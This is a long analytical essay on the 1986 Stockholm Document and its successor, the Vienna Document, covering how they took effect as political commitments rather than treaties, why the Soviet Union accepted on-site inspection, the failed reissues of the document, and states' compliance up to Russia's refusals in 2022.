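The Stockholm Document took effect 101 days after the conference, without waiting for anyone's consent. The negotiators chose the starting date to give defence ministries some time to prepare. The start still needed special arrangements, because several of the rules depend on notice given long in advance. An exercise starting on 10 January 1987 would have required notification by 29 November 1986, before the document took effect.

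A chairman's statement, which the University of Minnesota's Human Rights Library reproduces with the Stockholm Document's other annexes, set transitional rules. Exercises that began in the first 42 days of 1987 came under the old Helsinki rules, though the states promised to "make every effort" to apply the new ones. The states moved the deadline for the first annual calendar from 15 November to 15 December 1986. The permanent rule required two years' notice of exercises with more than 75,000 troops, which was impossible for 1987, so a state could hold one that year if it was in the first calendar. The states were also to report by 15 December any exercises with more than 40,000 troops that they planned for 1988.

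The first duties therefore fell due 84 days after the conference ended, more than two weeks before the document formally took effect. A treaty could have contained similar provisions, and some treaties apply provisionally before ratification. But states have to negotiate this as an exception, and in several countries the legislature may object.

### What the form did not shorten

The Stockholm conference lasted 32 months, and the measures it agreed on took effect three months later. Negotiation took up about nine-tenths of the nearly three years between the conference's opening and the day the measures took effect.

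Before that, the Madrid meeting had needed almost three years to agree on the conference's mandate, among other things. The Vienna Document 1990 took another 20 months, and the 2011 version came twelve years after the previous one. In each case every participating State had to accept every line. The record from Stockholm doesn't show that the political form made the bargaining easier. It may have, as Abbott and Snidal would expect, because governments will concede more when they can change the text later and no legislature will scrutinize it. But most of the delay came from a disagreement about whether to have concrete measures at all, and it ended when the Soviet leadership changed its mind about inspection, which no choice of legal form would have brought forward.

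### Carrying it out at home

Governments could start so quickly because the measures concern armed forces they already control. A defence minister can order a general staff to report its plans for the coming year and a garrison to let four foreign officers drive through a training area. No private company or citizen has to do anything. In the United States the President gives such orders as commander-in-chief, and in most of Europe the government directs the armed forces without a new law for each order.

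Britain's handling of the Stockholm Document shows how small a part a parliament could play. On 9 December 1986, little more than three weeks before the measures were due to start, a member of parliament, Gavin Strang, asked what the government was doing to publish the text, as paragraph 103 required. According to Hansard (1986), the official record of debates, the Foreign Office minister Tim Eggar replied that it had come out as a Command Paper on 28 November. Copies were in the House of Commons library, and the government had announced the publication in an arms control bulletin sent to 3,500 people and organisations. The government was informing Parliament of a commitment already settled, whereas by convention it would have laid a treaty that needed ratification before Parliament for 21 sitting days first, so that members could ask for a debate.

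German governments have had similar freedom. In 2001 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint that the government should have sought parliament's consent to NATO's new Strategic Concept, a political document that greatly widened the alliance's tasks. The court held that the concept did not amend the NATO treaty, so the constitutional rule on consent to treaties did not apply.

#### Immunity for inspectors

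The Stockholm Document reached beyond the armed forces in one respect, because paragraphs 51 and 85 promise observers and inspectors the privileges and immunities of diplomats. A minister can tell soldiers not to detain a foreign inspector, but has no power to make a judge dismiss a case against that inspector over a road accident.

Countries gave inspectors diplomatic privileges and immunities in different ways. A government that may accredit temporary diplomats can cover inspectors under existing law. Under the Stockholm Document, the inspecting state supplies the information for diplomatic visas with its request, which makes this easier. British courts do not apply an international agreement unless Parliament has made it part of domestic law, so Parliament passed the Arms Control and Disarmament (Privileges and Immunities) Act in 1988, more than a year after the measures had taken effect.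 Because the commitment was political, Britain did not have to ratify it, but it still needed the Act, as it would have for a treaty.

#### The limit in American law

American law restricts what a president may promise in this way. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, as now worded, bars the government from obliging the United States to reduce or limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", except by treaty or with further legislation. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, while legislation needs majorities in both houses. President Richard Nixon used legislation in 1972 for the interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic missiles.

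The Stockholm measures do not fall under this provision. They require the United States to announce exercises in Europe and let others observe them, but not to give up any soldiers or tanks. The ceilings on very large exercises come closer to falling under it, particularly since 1992, but they limit what an army does in a given year, not its size. A lawyer for the government could add that a political commitment does not "oblige" the United States in the legal sense. That argument goes too far, because it would let a president disarm the country by political declaration.

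Governments once used a politically binding agreement to limit troop numbers. In July 1992 the CFE states signed CFE-1A, in which each declared a ceiling for its military personnel in Europe. The American ceiling was 250,000, well above what Washington then planned to keep there, so the agreement required no American reduction. This suggests that politically binding agreements can include limits as long as the limits are not burdensome.

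Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, used freedom-of-information requests to collect nonbinding agreements that American agencies had concluded. They found that the executive branch relied heavily on such agreements, with little oversight. A law passed in December 2022 now requires the government to report the more important ones to Congress. A new Vienna Document would probably have to be reported, but Congress would still have no vote on it.

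### Changing the rules by decision

The greater advantage of a politically binding document may be that it is easier to amend. Every party to the CFE Treaty had to ratify its 1999 revision, which never took effect. Amending the Vienna Document takes only a decision by the Forum for Security Co-operation, made up of the diplomats who discuss the document's operation all year. If none of the 57 states objects, the change normally applies the same day.

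Before 2010, the Forum could adopt decisions about the Vienna Document but had no agreed way to work them into the text, and governments saved larger changes for a complete new version. In *The OSCE Forum for Security Co-operation (FSC)*, a thirtieth-anniversary history of the Forum, Simonet (2022) counts 33 substantive decisions on the document between 1995 and 2011, or about two a year.

On 19 May 2010 the Forum adopted a procedure called Vienna Document Plus. A decision with this label takes effect at once alongside the printed text, and the states incorporate all such decisions into a new edition at a special meeting every five years. Shakirov says the idea came from Russia and restarted stalled negotiations. The talks had stalled partly because, after Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007, some Western states did not want to discuss its proposals for the Vienna Document. The Vienna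 Document 2011 was the first edition produced under the procedure, though Simonet calls its changes "cosmetic".

The Forum adopted four more Plus decisions in 2012 and 2013. Russia proposed two of them, one on announcing exercises below the thresholds and the other on how long visits to air bases should last. Simonet had found no further decision of substance on the document by October 2022, although the formal procedure for changing it had never been easier. The Forum's total output also fell, from 21 decisions and other documents in 2011 to one in the first months of 2022.

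### The missed reissues of 2016 and 2021

The first five-yearly reissue of the Vienna Document was due in 2016. The new edition considered at the special meeting that November would only have added the four decisions of 2012 and 2013. In the American statement at the meeting, *Reissuing the Vienna Document 2011*, Panico (2016) called this "a fairly simple task", since all the states had already adopted the decisions and were carrying them out. Russia refused to reissue the document, and Panico accused it of politicising "the very process it supported and promoted in 2010".

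The meeting of 20 October 2021 lasted fifty minutes and had the same result. The OSCE's *Special Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation* (2021) contains the fullest statement of each side's case. Britain and Canada treated the reissue as an administrative matter. Their inspectors needed to be sure that they and their hosts were working from the same text, and Canada compared it to version control. The problem was real but manageable, because in 2020 the Forum's co-ordinator for the Vienna Document had compiled the 2011 text, the later decisions and all pending proposals into a compendium.

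Russia gave five reasons for withholding its consent. The first was that paragraph 152, which provides for the reissue, contains the phrase "as appropriate", from which Russia concluded that the paragraph was "a recommendation, rather than an obligation". On that reading, the states had to hold the meeting but did not have to agree at it. Britain replied in effect that Russia was reneging on a commitment. Russia had the stronger argument, and not only because of the wording. A rule that a body must reach a certain decision can hardly bind anyone if the body decides by consensus, because consensus is meant to let each member refuse.

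Its second argument was weaker. Russia said that states had never regarded a reissue as purely technical, and that heads of state or government had adopted nearly all earlier versions, each with important changes. This fairly describes the 1990s, but Russia had accepted the 2011 edition, with its small changes, and had promoted a procedure meant to make such editions routine.

Russia's other three reasons concerned politics in Europe. It argued that a new edition would send "a false political signal" that all was well. It repeated that NATO would first have to give up its policy of "containment", and it wanted normal relations restored, including military ones. Finally, it said that confidence-building measures had made most progress alongside agreements on conventional arms, in periods of co-operation. Until such a period returned, it wanted the Forum to concentrate on carrying out the existing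 text.

Western governments instead concluded from the same facts that states need such measures most when they distrust each other. The history partly supports each side. The Madrid meeting agreed on the mandate for Stockholm in 1983, at one of the worst points of the Cold War, so states can decide to negotiate even during a confrontation. Yet the conference produced nothing of substance until relations improved in 1986, and the largest additions came between 1990 and 1994. Shakirov thinks Russia's view of the history is justified, but still advised Moscow in 2019 to accept small Vienna Document Plus decisions as a sign of goodwill, without calling them modernisation. Russia could have kept the document alive this way while giving up almost nothing, but it did not take the advice.

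In October 2019, 34 states jointly proposed updating the Vienna Document to lower the thresholds for notification and observation, improve access to exercises begun without warning, and allow an extra inspection, outside the quota, when a state raises concerns about unusual activity. The American delegation told the 2021 meeting that such an inspection could have answered Ukraine's questions about the Russian build-up that spring. That is possible, but Russia had just declined to attend the consultations that the existing text provided for, and there is little reason to think it would have admitted additional inspectors. France complained that Russia would not even discuss the proposal. *OSCE Ministerial Council*, a joint statement on the document by governments that wanted an update, invoked the Forum's 2010 decision on the Plus procedure, but this did not change Russia's position.

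The Vienna Document remained in effect after both failures. In 2021 the United States and the European Union both put on record that the 2011 text and the later decisions still applied, and Russia assumed the same in its own statement. The document has no expiry date, so it did not lapse as some arms control treaties have, and a state that blocks a reissue only preserves the old rules. This suited Russia, which had learned to use the thresholds and exemptions in those rules.

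### The date due in 2026

The third reissue was due in 2026. On 1 July that year, according to the OSCE (2026), the Forum heard statements about the war in Ukraine, which Russia's delegation still called a "special military operation", and an American call to reform the OSCE. The director of the Conflict Prevention Centre also circulated an informal paper on arms control on behalf of the Secretary General. A new Vienna Document was not among these items. The special meetings of 2016 and 2021 were both in the autumn, so the July agenda does not show what happened later in the year. But Russia had set its conditions four months before the full-scale invasion, when it was asking NATO for normal military relations, and the war has made those conditions harder to meet.

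## Why governments accepted foreign inspectors

The political form let the Stockholm measures start within months, but that does not explain why the Soviet Union agreed to inspection. It had rejected Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for inspection flights as espionage, and until August 1986 it refused to let foreign officers check military activities on its territory. A commitment short of a treaty may have seemed less risky, or the limits on inspection may have been tight enough for the generals to accept. Or perhaps Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, had changed Soviet policy so much that he would have accepted inspectors under a treaty too. The negotiations of 1984 to 1986 and the treaties that followed provide evidence on all three explanations.

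### NATO's measures and the Soviet declarations

When the Stockholm conference opened in January 1984, the other East-West arms talks had all stopped. The Soviet delegation had walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1983, after the West German parliament accepted new American missiles, and the talks on strategic weapons and on troops in Central Europe broke off soon afterwards. *Overcoming the Second Cold War*, Kosaka's study of British, French and American archives, shows that Western European governments at first valued the conference mainly as a place where the two sides could still talk.

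NATO wanted exchanges of information, notice of exercises, observers and inspection. The Soviet Union and its allies made six proposals: a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, a treaty on the non-use of force, a freeze on military budgets, a ban on chemical weapons in Europe, nuclear-free zones and, last, further work on the Helsinki measures. Kosaka takes this list from John Borawski's 1987 history of the conference. Western diplomats called the first five proposals "declaratory", and inspectors could not have verified a pledge such as no first use of nuclear weapons.

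In April 1984, the Western Europeans proposed discussing the non-use of force if the Soviet Union would discuss concrete measures. President Ronald Reagan made the same offer to the Soviet leader, Konstantin Chernenko, in a letter that month and publicly in June. The offer conceded little, since the United Nations Charter already prohibits the use of force. Robert Barry, who led the American delegation at the end of the conference, later testified that Western diplomats filled the part of the text on the non-use of force with their own themes, such as human rights and terrorism, until the Eastern side lost interest in it. His testimony is in *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986), a hearing record from the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, most of whose members sit in Congress.

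The trade took effect only in 1985, when Reagan and Gorbachev were preparing to meet in Geneva and wanted some progress to announce. In September, Barry's predecessor, James Goodby, agreed with Soviet diplomats in Moscow on an outline of the final document. It covered the non-use of force, notice of exercises "including information and verification", observers, and limits on military activities. In October, all 35 states accepted a "gentlemen's agreement" to work only on subjects in the outline, which removed no-first-use and similar proposals from the talks. According to Kosaka, Stockholm was the only arms negotiation in which the November summit's joint statement noted any progress. But the two sides had not settled whether verification meant admitting foreign inspectors.

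### The Soviet decision

On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. He also dropped the Soviet demand that the Stockholm measures cover naval exercises. Around this time he suggested that the Soviet Union might accept on-site inspection in arms control. His diplomats in Stockholm said that he had meant agreements on arms control and disarmament, and that inspection was not "appropriate" for confidence-building measures. Barry reported this to the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe in written answers after a hearing in March 1986. He predicted that the Soviet Union would eventually give way, because it needed an agreement if the conference was to continue after 1986, as it wanted.

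Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, finds that Gorbachev at first wanted better relations but had no concrete plan, and that Soviet diplomacy changed little even after the January announcement. Hotta attributes the eventual decision to three people: Gorbachev, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, who had no diplomatic experience and listened to his subordinates, and Oleg Grinevsky, the Soviet ambassador at the conference. Together they overcame opposition from the military and the KGB. Hotta concludes that the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 was not decisive, although it had embarrassed a secretive government in front of the whole of Europe.

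Gorbachev (1986), in *У переломной черты* ("At the turning point"), told a closed meeting of ambassadors and officials on 28 May that they must quickly learn to turn ideas into concrete actions abroad. On 26 June he invited Grinevsky to a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, a highly unusual honour for an ambassador. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, spoke against inspection, and Gorbachev sided with Grinevsky. This account of the Politburo meeting comes from the memoir that Grinevsky wrote with Lynn Hansen, the deputy head of the American delegation. Grinevsky had good reason to remember the meeting favourably, but later events are consistent with the account. Soviet diplomats began to hint that they would accept inspection, and on 29 August Akhromeyev himself came to Stockholm to announce that the Soviet Union would do so. His announcement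 left other governments little reason to doubt that the Soviet army had been ordered to accept inspection.

By then some Western governments had been ready to do without inspection. On 17 June, British officials drafted a compromise that included concessions on it. On 25 June, the day before the Politburo met, West Germany gave Britain a draft that offered better terms for observers instead of inspection. The two governments merged their drafts, the rest of NATO endorsed the result by mid-July, and the British and West German ambassadors gave it to their Soviet colleague. According to Kosaka, inspection was so controversial that even this package did not include it. When the Soviet Union accepted inspection in August, much of Western Europe had apparently stopped expecting it to.

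The United States still insisted on inspection, and Barry said in written answers that there would be no agreement without it. In May, at a meeting in Bern on contacts between people in East and West, the American delegation had blocked a text that its allies wanted. Barry thought this made his threats to walk away from Stockholm more credible. The allies believed the threats, and on 9 September the British foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, went to Washington to argue against "another Berne".

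### Quotas and aircraft

After Akhromeyev's announcement, negotiators had three weeks to settle how inspection would work. NATO wanted to limit how many inspections each state could request. Even with one request each, its sixteen members could have sent sixteen teams to the Soviet Union in a year. The Warsaw Pact, which had seven members, wanted to limit how many inspections each state had to receive. British and Soviet diplomats agreed to limit the number received, as the Soviet Union wished, but to set the limit at three a year instead of one or two.

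The argument about aircraft was harder to settle. The United States first wanted inspectors to fly in their own planes. The Soviet Union, worried about spying, insisted that the host provide both plane and crew. According to the Los Angeles Times, NATO feared that a host might supply defective planes to thwart an inspection, and proposed using planes from neutral countries. By early September, senior Western diplomats were warning that the dispute could wreck the conference.

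On 17 September, two days before the deadline, the *New York Times* reported that Washington was prepared to accept Soviet aircraft. Barry told the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe that the leak had been damaging, though he doubted that he could have won agreement on neutral aircraft even without it. The Eastern delegations were refusing to draft anything on the neutral-aircraft proposal until the last day, when it would lapse. West Germany then offered the deliberately vague wording in the final text, under which the inspecting and inspected governments choose an aircraft by mutual agreement. Barry acknowledged to the commission that the East, which had insisted on planes from the inspected state, had done better out of this compromise, and that neutral planes would have been more credible.

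The West also made concessions elsewhere in the document in return for inspection. It gave up the exchange of information on forces, and it accepted a threshold of 13,000 troops for notice of exercises, halfway between the 6,000 it had wanted and the 20,000 the Eastern side had proposed in 1985. Some allies had been willing to concede a permanent consultative body as well, because they thought it would make inspection more acceptable to Moscow, but the Soviet Union accepted inspection without it.

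### Reluctant armies

The Soviet military had reasons beyond habit for resisting inspection. *Lessons Learned from the Process towards CSBMs and Disarmament in Europe* (Lundin, 2019) retells a story from Grinevsky, who tried to persuade Akhromeyev's predecessor, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, that openness would expose NATO's aggressive plans. Ogarkov unfolded a map of a recent exercise, with five arrows running into West Germany and shading along the border where Soviet forces would make tens or even hundreds of nuclear strikes. "We train for offensive, but not defensive operations," he explained, so the army could not accept compulsory notice, exchanges of information or any kind of control. Grinevsky published the story some 25 years later, so the words may not be exact. The reasoning is plausible, because an army that rehearses an attack has more to hide from inspectors than one that rehearses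 a defence.

Lundin, a Swedish diplomat who worked on disarmament during the conference, writes that the military strongly resisted inspection in several countries, "not only in Moscow". Officers in the neutral countries worried that the new rules would limit their preparations for defence. Yugoslavia showed little interest in openness of any kind. The United States refused to give notice of naval movements because it wanted complete freedom of action for its fleets in the Mediterranean and the North Sea. When foreign observers first watched large exercises in West Germany, from 1987, Lundin noticed that Western commanders worried about what the observers might learn from seeing reinforcements arrive. Many officers on both sides had been content with the old voluntary visits, where the hosts served good meals but disclosed little.

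NATO's armies also shaped the rules on exercises. Barry's delegation opposed a proposal by neutral states to cap the size and length of exercises, because NATO's were the largest. Lundin suggested a sliding scale that would let states hold larger exercises if they announced them earlier. Western governments rejected this because they wanted to hold large exercises on alert. They also requested the exemption for exercises begun without warning, as Barry told the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe. Russia later used this exemption heavily.

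In several capitals, civilians who wanted to see more of the other side's forces had to overrule or reassure soldiers who wanted to limit what foreign inspectors could see at home. Lundin mentions civilian Pentagon officials among those who pressed for openness. Moscow differed in that its General Staff had far more secrets to lose and, until 1986, usually got its way.

### Did it help that the document was not a treaty?

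After the conference, Barry said "politically binding" meant that all the participants had made "solemn undertakings to comply". If one of them broke its word, the others could inspect it and suspend their own obligations. This could have given Soviet generals some reassurance, because their government could stop inspections that went badly without withdrawing from a treaty. A politically binding agreement also suited the US government, since the Senate had never approved the previous arms control agreement with the Soviet Union, the SALT II treaty of 1979.

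The politically binding form had been part of the mandate since September 1983, yet the Soviet Union refused inspection on those terms for almost three years. The form did not change in 1986, so it cannot explain why the Soviet Union accepted inspection that year. At most, it made that change of position easier.

The arguments that Soviet diplomats used in Stockholm count against even that. They wanted a treaty on the non-use of force, so they had no general objection to legal commitments. They said that inspection belonged in disarmament agreements, which would normally be treaties, and not among confidence-building measures. They saw the modest nature of the Stockholm measures as a reason to keep inspectors out. Neither Kosaka nor Lundin reports any Soviet official arguing the opposite, that inspection was tolerable because the document would not be legally binding. Soviet officials may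 have argued this in private, but the published accounts describe a quarrel about secrecy.

### Inspection under treaties

If governments had accepted inspectors only because the commitment was political, the treaties of the next few years should have given inspectors less access. They mostly gave more:

| | Form | Where inspectors could go | Could the host refuse? | Visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
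| Stockholm Document, 1986 | Political | An area of the inspecting state's choice, but not into military installations | No, within the quota | 3 per host |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Treaty | Listed missile sites, including buildings large enough to hold a missile | No | 20 at short notice by each side at first, besides other kinds |
| CFE Treaty, 1990: declared sites | Treaty | Declared garrisons and depots, including sheds with wide doors | No | In time, 15 per cent of declared units |
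| CFE Treaty, 1990: other places | Treaty | An area of up to 65 square kilometres | Yes, but it had to offer other assurances | A small part of the CFE quota |
| CFE-1A, 1992 | Political | Sites visited under the CFE Treaty | As under the CFE Treaty | None of its own |

The INF Treaty went furthest in admitting foreign inspectors. In the summer of 1988, American teams carried out more than a hundred inspections in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe to check the first declarations. Soviet teams did the same in the West. JPRS's *Arms Control* (1988), an American collection of translated news reports, lists a TASS dispatch of 24 August on a Soviet team's arrival at Comiso, a base for American cruise missiles in Sicily. Each side could also station up to thirty inspectors outside the gates of one of the other's missile plants for up to thirteen years, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and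 the Soviets at Magna in Utah.

By 1987 some of the resistance to inspection came from the Americans. They had proposed a right to inspect suspicious sites anywhere, but withdrew the proposal in August, once the Soviet Union seemed willing to accept it and American agencies had thought about Soviet officers visiting American weapons plants. The two governments had also agreed by then to abolish the whole class of missiles under negotiation, which is easier to verify than a limit.

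Treaties could allow intrusive inspection, but the politically binding Stockholm Document gave inspecting states more choice over where to inspect. The INF Treaty gave no right to visit unlisted places, and under the CFE Treaty a host could refuse an inspection outside the declared sites. The Stockholm Document let the inspecting state choose the area and allowed no refusal within the quota. Each agreement probably balanced the choice of place against the depth of access. Governments could accept inspectors in any training area because the inspectors had to stay out of the buildings. Where inspectors could enter buildings, governments wanted to know in advance which ones, or to keep the right to refuse.

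The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 didn't settle the dispute over whose aircraft to use either. It allows a state to insist that foreign observers use an aircraft the state provides, much as the Soviet Union had wanted in Stockholm.

### The 1992 agreement on troop numbers

CFE-1A, the politically binding agreement on troop ceilings, gave governments 40 months to bring their land and air forces in Europe within the limits. Russia's ceiling was 1,450,000 troops and Germany's was 345,000. States also reported their troop numbers to each other, and inspectors visiting a garrison under the CFE Treaty could check its reported figure.

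CFE-1A shows that governments will sometimes accept both numerical limits and on-site checks in a document without legal force. It is not a very demanding test, though, because the ceilings were mostly generous. Germany's ceiling of 345,000 for its army and air force repeated a legal limit it had already accepted in the 1990 treaty on its reunification. The checks also depended on inspectors working under the CFE Treaty. Without them, CFE-1A would have needed its own, and nobody knows whether the signatories would have agreed to that in a political document.

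Kal Raustiala found that non-binding agreements usually come with weak monitoring. The Stockholm Document, the evaluation visits of 1990 and CFE-1A are exceptions, because each combines a political commitment with on-site checks. But they are hardly independent of one another, since largely the same governments negotiated them within six years, at the end of the Cold War, when most of those governments wanted to show that they were no longer a threat. They show that the combination is possible but not that it is likely elsewhere, so Raustiala's general pattern can stand with one European exception.

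### The limits on inspection

Lundin thinks there were too few inspections to do much against surprise attack, and that they mattered mainly as a breakthrough in principle. The limits on inspections, especially the rule that kept inspectors out of military installations, look like limits a general staff would ask for.

It is hard to attribute Gorbachev's decision entirely to the limits, because he overruled Akhromeyev in June and the negotiators did not agree on the quota and the aircraft until September. He may well have assumed that the details would be tolerable, especially since the Western drafts that summer were so mild. The limits probably made his decision easier for the General Staff to carry out and helped the two sides finish on time.

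Fifteen months later the Soviet Union accepted far more intrusive inspection in the INF Treaty, so it did not need tight limits for long. It may have been able to accept the INF inspections because the Stockholm ones had come first and done no harm. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in late 1986, called mandatory inspection a precedent for the nuclear and chemical talks in Geneva, and Kosaka writes that Stockholm paved the way for inspection in four later treaties. Barry expected the first inspections to provide a model for the "much more demanding task" of monitoring arms reductions. The American visit near Minsk took place three months before the INF Treaty was signed, but this does not show that Soviet leaders accepted INF inspectors because of that visit. Lundin advises "extreme caution" about causes in this period, and points out that an agreement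 on inspection can result from better relations as well as be a first step towards them.

The limits on inspection may better explain why it lasted. When Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007, it stopped accepting inspections under that treaty but kept accepting the lighter ones under the Vienna Document.

### Gorbachev's change of policy

Most of the evidence suggests that the Soviet Union accepted foreign inspectors because of Gorbachev. Chernenko's government had refused the same NATO demand, under the same mandate and for the same kind of politically binding agreement. Under Gorbachev, the Soviet Union accepted foreign monitors in three very different kinds of agreement. In May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences made an arrangement with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, and by July American seismologists were setting up instruments near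 the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union then accepted inspection in the politically binding Stockholm Document that September and in the INF Treaty at the end of 1987. Since these agreements came within nineteen months and had different legal forms, legal form was probably not the reason it accepted monitors.

The Stockholm conference might not have produced an agreement on inspection if the other governments had acted differently. Gorbachev had been in power for fifteen months before he overruled his marshal, and for much of that time his diplomats still argued that inspection was inappropriate. Several things pushed him to decide that summer. The conference had a fixed closing date, he wanted it to lead to talks on troop reductions, the Americans seemed ready to leave without an agreement, and Grinevsky was willing to argue with the General Staff in front of the Politburo.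 In a Los Angeles Times report on the final night, Grinevsky linked the inspection agreement to Gorbachev's promise of more openness.

Gorbachev would probably have accepted a treaty with the same inspections in 1986. Making the Stockholm Document politically rather than legally binding seems to have done little to persuade the Soviet Union to let inspectors in, though it avoided the wait for 35 ratifications.

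## How well states complied

Soviet and then Russian governments admitted foreign inspectors from August 1987 until January 2022, a period that included the break-up of the Soviet Union, two wars in Chechnya, a war with Georgia and the annexation of Crimea. Most other participating States also complied, and most still do. Compliance was weakest where armies were fighting, and Russia's ended almost entirely around the time of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

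### Inspections and visits in numbers

Governments share most of the evidence on compliance only with each other. *The OSCE as a Yardstick for Multilateral Security* (Douglas, 2025) lists the Vienna Document's exchanges among those closed to the public. According to the OSCE's *Confidence- and security-building*, the Conflict Prevention Centre uses the data to prepare monthly, quarterly and annual reports on implementation, but few of the totals are published.

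Figures are scarcest for the early years. Schärli's assessment of the Stockholm Document used the reports of 18 inspections. For 1992 to 2012, Wikipedia's article *Vienna Document* gives an average of 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year, citing an American defence programme that prepares sites for treaty inspections. The OSCE's own count for 2012 is fairly close, at 83 inspections and 34 evaluation visits (OSCE 2013). If the averages are right, officers made about 1,900 inspections and 950 evaluation visits in those 21 years.

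Inspections have probably increased since the 1980s mostly because the number of participating States rose from 35 to more than 50 and because, from 1995, governments could request an inspection without declaring a doubt about the host's compliance. By 2012 the quota of three per host state allowed roughly 160 inspections a year across the zone of application, and states used about half of them. Russia's quota often filled up early in the year, however, so a government could be unable to inspect Russia even though other states' quotas still had room.

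These totals show how often governments used their right to inspect, but they are a poor measure of how well hosts behaved because they leave out the requests that hosts refused. Von Arx, who co-ordinated the revision talks, called the level of implementation "exceptionally high" in 2011. He knew the system well, but he had a reason to praise it because he was trying to persuade governments to update it.

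Better evidence of compliance comes from the years when relations were bad. By the end of October 2014, 27 states had taken part in 19 verification activities in Ukraine, according to an OSCE fact sheet that Shakirov cites. No state has to accept more than three inspections and fifteen evaluation visits a year, so Ukraine accepted at least one of the 19 voluntarily. Over the same period, eleven states carried out five such activities in Russia. One of them was Ukraine, whose officers Russia let in to check on its forces in the same year that it annexed Crimea.

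NATO countries also received Russian inspectors. In April 2015 Russia used the Vienna Document to send a team to Joint Warrior, a NATO exercise off Scotland. A team from Russia and Belarus inspected the United Kingdom in April 2018, the month after Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats over a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury.

### Missing data and late notices

States have a good record of supplying the yearly description of their forces. In 2023, 52 of the 57 participating States (91 per cent) supplied theirs on time, according to the European Leadership Network. Some others were late, and Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan do not usually supply one. Liechtenstein has no army, so its return takes little work, but 52 is still a high number for the year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

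Voluntary exchanges get fewer replies than politically binding ones. Douglas found that 40 states answered an optional OSCE questionnaire on women, peace and security in 2024. Only 15 answered one on children and armed conflict, which a small group of states had introduced without a consensus decision. The subjects are too different to compare directly, but the gap suggests that governments take a political obligation more seriously than an invitation.

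Data submitted on time can still contain errors. Since 2024 states have been able to exchange their data through iMARS, an online system whose display makes errors easier to notice. Officials told Douglas that governments have become more careful about what they report as a result. Some states do not use the system, and they face no penalty.

Governments argue more about notices of exercises than about the yearly data. NATO has long complained that Russia divides its exercises to stay below the thresholds. Russia also has complaints about the West. *How Russia's retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security* (Rosa-Hernández, 2023) reports that Russia has accused 29 participating States, more than half of the OSCE's members, of failing to send certain notices on time. The 29 include the United States and Ukraine. In March 2023 Konstantin Gavrilov, the head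 of the Russian delegation in Vienna, also complained that Russia had learned about Orion-23, a large multinational exercise in France, from the press. By then some governments had stopped sending Russia information because of the invasion, so Russia was partly responsible.

### Refused visits and early quotas

A state can avoid unwelcome inspectors by letting its allies use up its annual inspection quota. The chairman's statement annexed to the Stockholm Document was meant to prevent this, but it relied on the allies' good faith. According to the European Leadership Network, Russia and Belarus have often used up their quotas early in the year by inviting each other. The Network gives no figures, so it is unclear how many other governments lost their chance to inspect.

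In 2021, at least, Russia let foreign personnel in to check on its forces. Sweden and Estonia sent personnel that spring because they were worried that Russia was not reducing its forces near Voronezh as it had led others to expect. They found no evidence that anyone was supplying stores, equipment or vehicles. In May Switzerland inspected areas in the Voronezh and Belgorod regions. The Swiss report remains restricted to participating States, according to Davis in *The Russia–Ukraine War and conventional arms control in Europe*, a chapter in SIPRI's 2023 yearbook. If all three visits were ordinary inspections, they filled Russia's quota for 2021, so no government could demand another when Russian troops massed near Ukraine again in November.

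The quota reopened in January 2022. Latvia asked to inspect parts of the Bryansk and Smolensk regions between 24 and 29 January, to find out how large the Russian troop movements there were and whether Russia should have given notice of them. Russia refused, citing Covid-19. It then stopped hosting all inspections and evaluation visits, giving the same reason.

Russia's appeal to Covid-19 had some basis, since infections there were rising fast that month. But Russian officers had visited Latvia to inspect its forces in November and December, also during the pandemic, and the Latvian defence ministry pointed out that Covid-19 had not stopped Russia from moving large numbers of its own troops. The minister, Artis Pabriks, called Russia's reason "a poor excuse". The argument was also weak under the rules, because the force majeure clause in earlier versions of the document protected the inspecting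 state, not the host.

### Places that inspectors could not reach

The Vienna Document relies on a host government that controls its territory and acknowledges the forces stationed there. Wars have left several parts of Europe without such a government.

Ukraine was formally the host in Crimea and the Donbas, but it could not escort anyone past the armed men who controlled the territory. The military visitors it invited in March 2014 never entered Crimea. In April, separatists in eastern Ukraine took hostage a German-led team of eight that was visiting under the same voluntary procedure as the March group. They released the last of the team about a week later, after the OSCE had tried to mediate.

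Nagorno-Karabakh posed the same problem for nearly three decades. Armenian forces held the region from the early 1990s, and Azerbaijan recovered it in campaigns in 2020 and 2023. Until then, Azerbaijan had the right to admit inspectors to the region but could not take them there.

Russia has recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states since its war with Georgia in 2008, and keeps troops in both. Georgia cannot report on those troops or show them to visitors. Russia could, but according to Rosa-Hernández, the United States complains that Russia supplies no information about its forces and equipment in either territory, or in Crimea. To report them as forces stationed in Georgia or Ukraine, Russia would have to concede that the territories belong to those countries.

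Chechnya was different because other governments accepted that it belonged to Russia and that Russia was the host. The obstacle there was the fighting. A government at war inside its own borders can say that a district is too dangerous for inspectors, who cannot disprove this without going there.

These areas were small, and inspectors could visit nearly all the rest of Europe. But inspections were most needed in these areas because they included the places where the next round of fighting was most likely to start.

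### What stopped after the invasion

Russia has admitted no inspectors since January 2022, and it later stopped supplying data on its forces. On 6 March 2023, its delegation confirmed that it was not providing that year's data. The European Leadership Network says Russia stopped sharing data in the weeks before the invasion of Ukraine, but that was when Russia stopped admitting inspectors, so the Network has probably treated two separate decisions as one.

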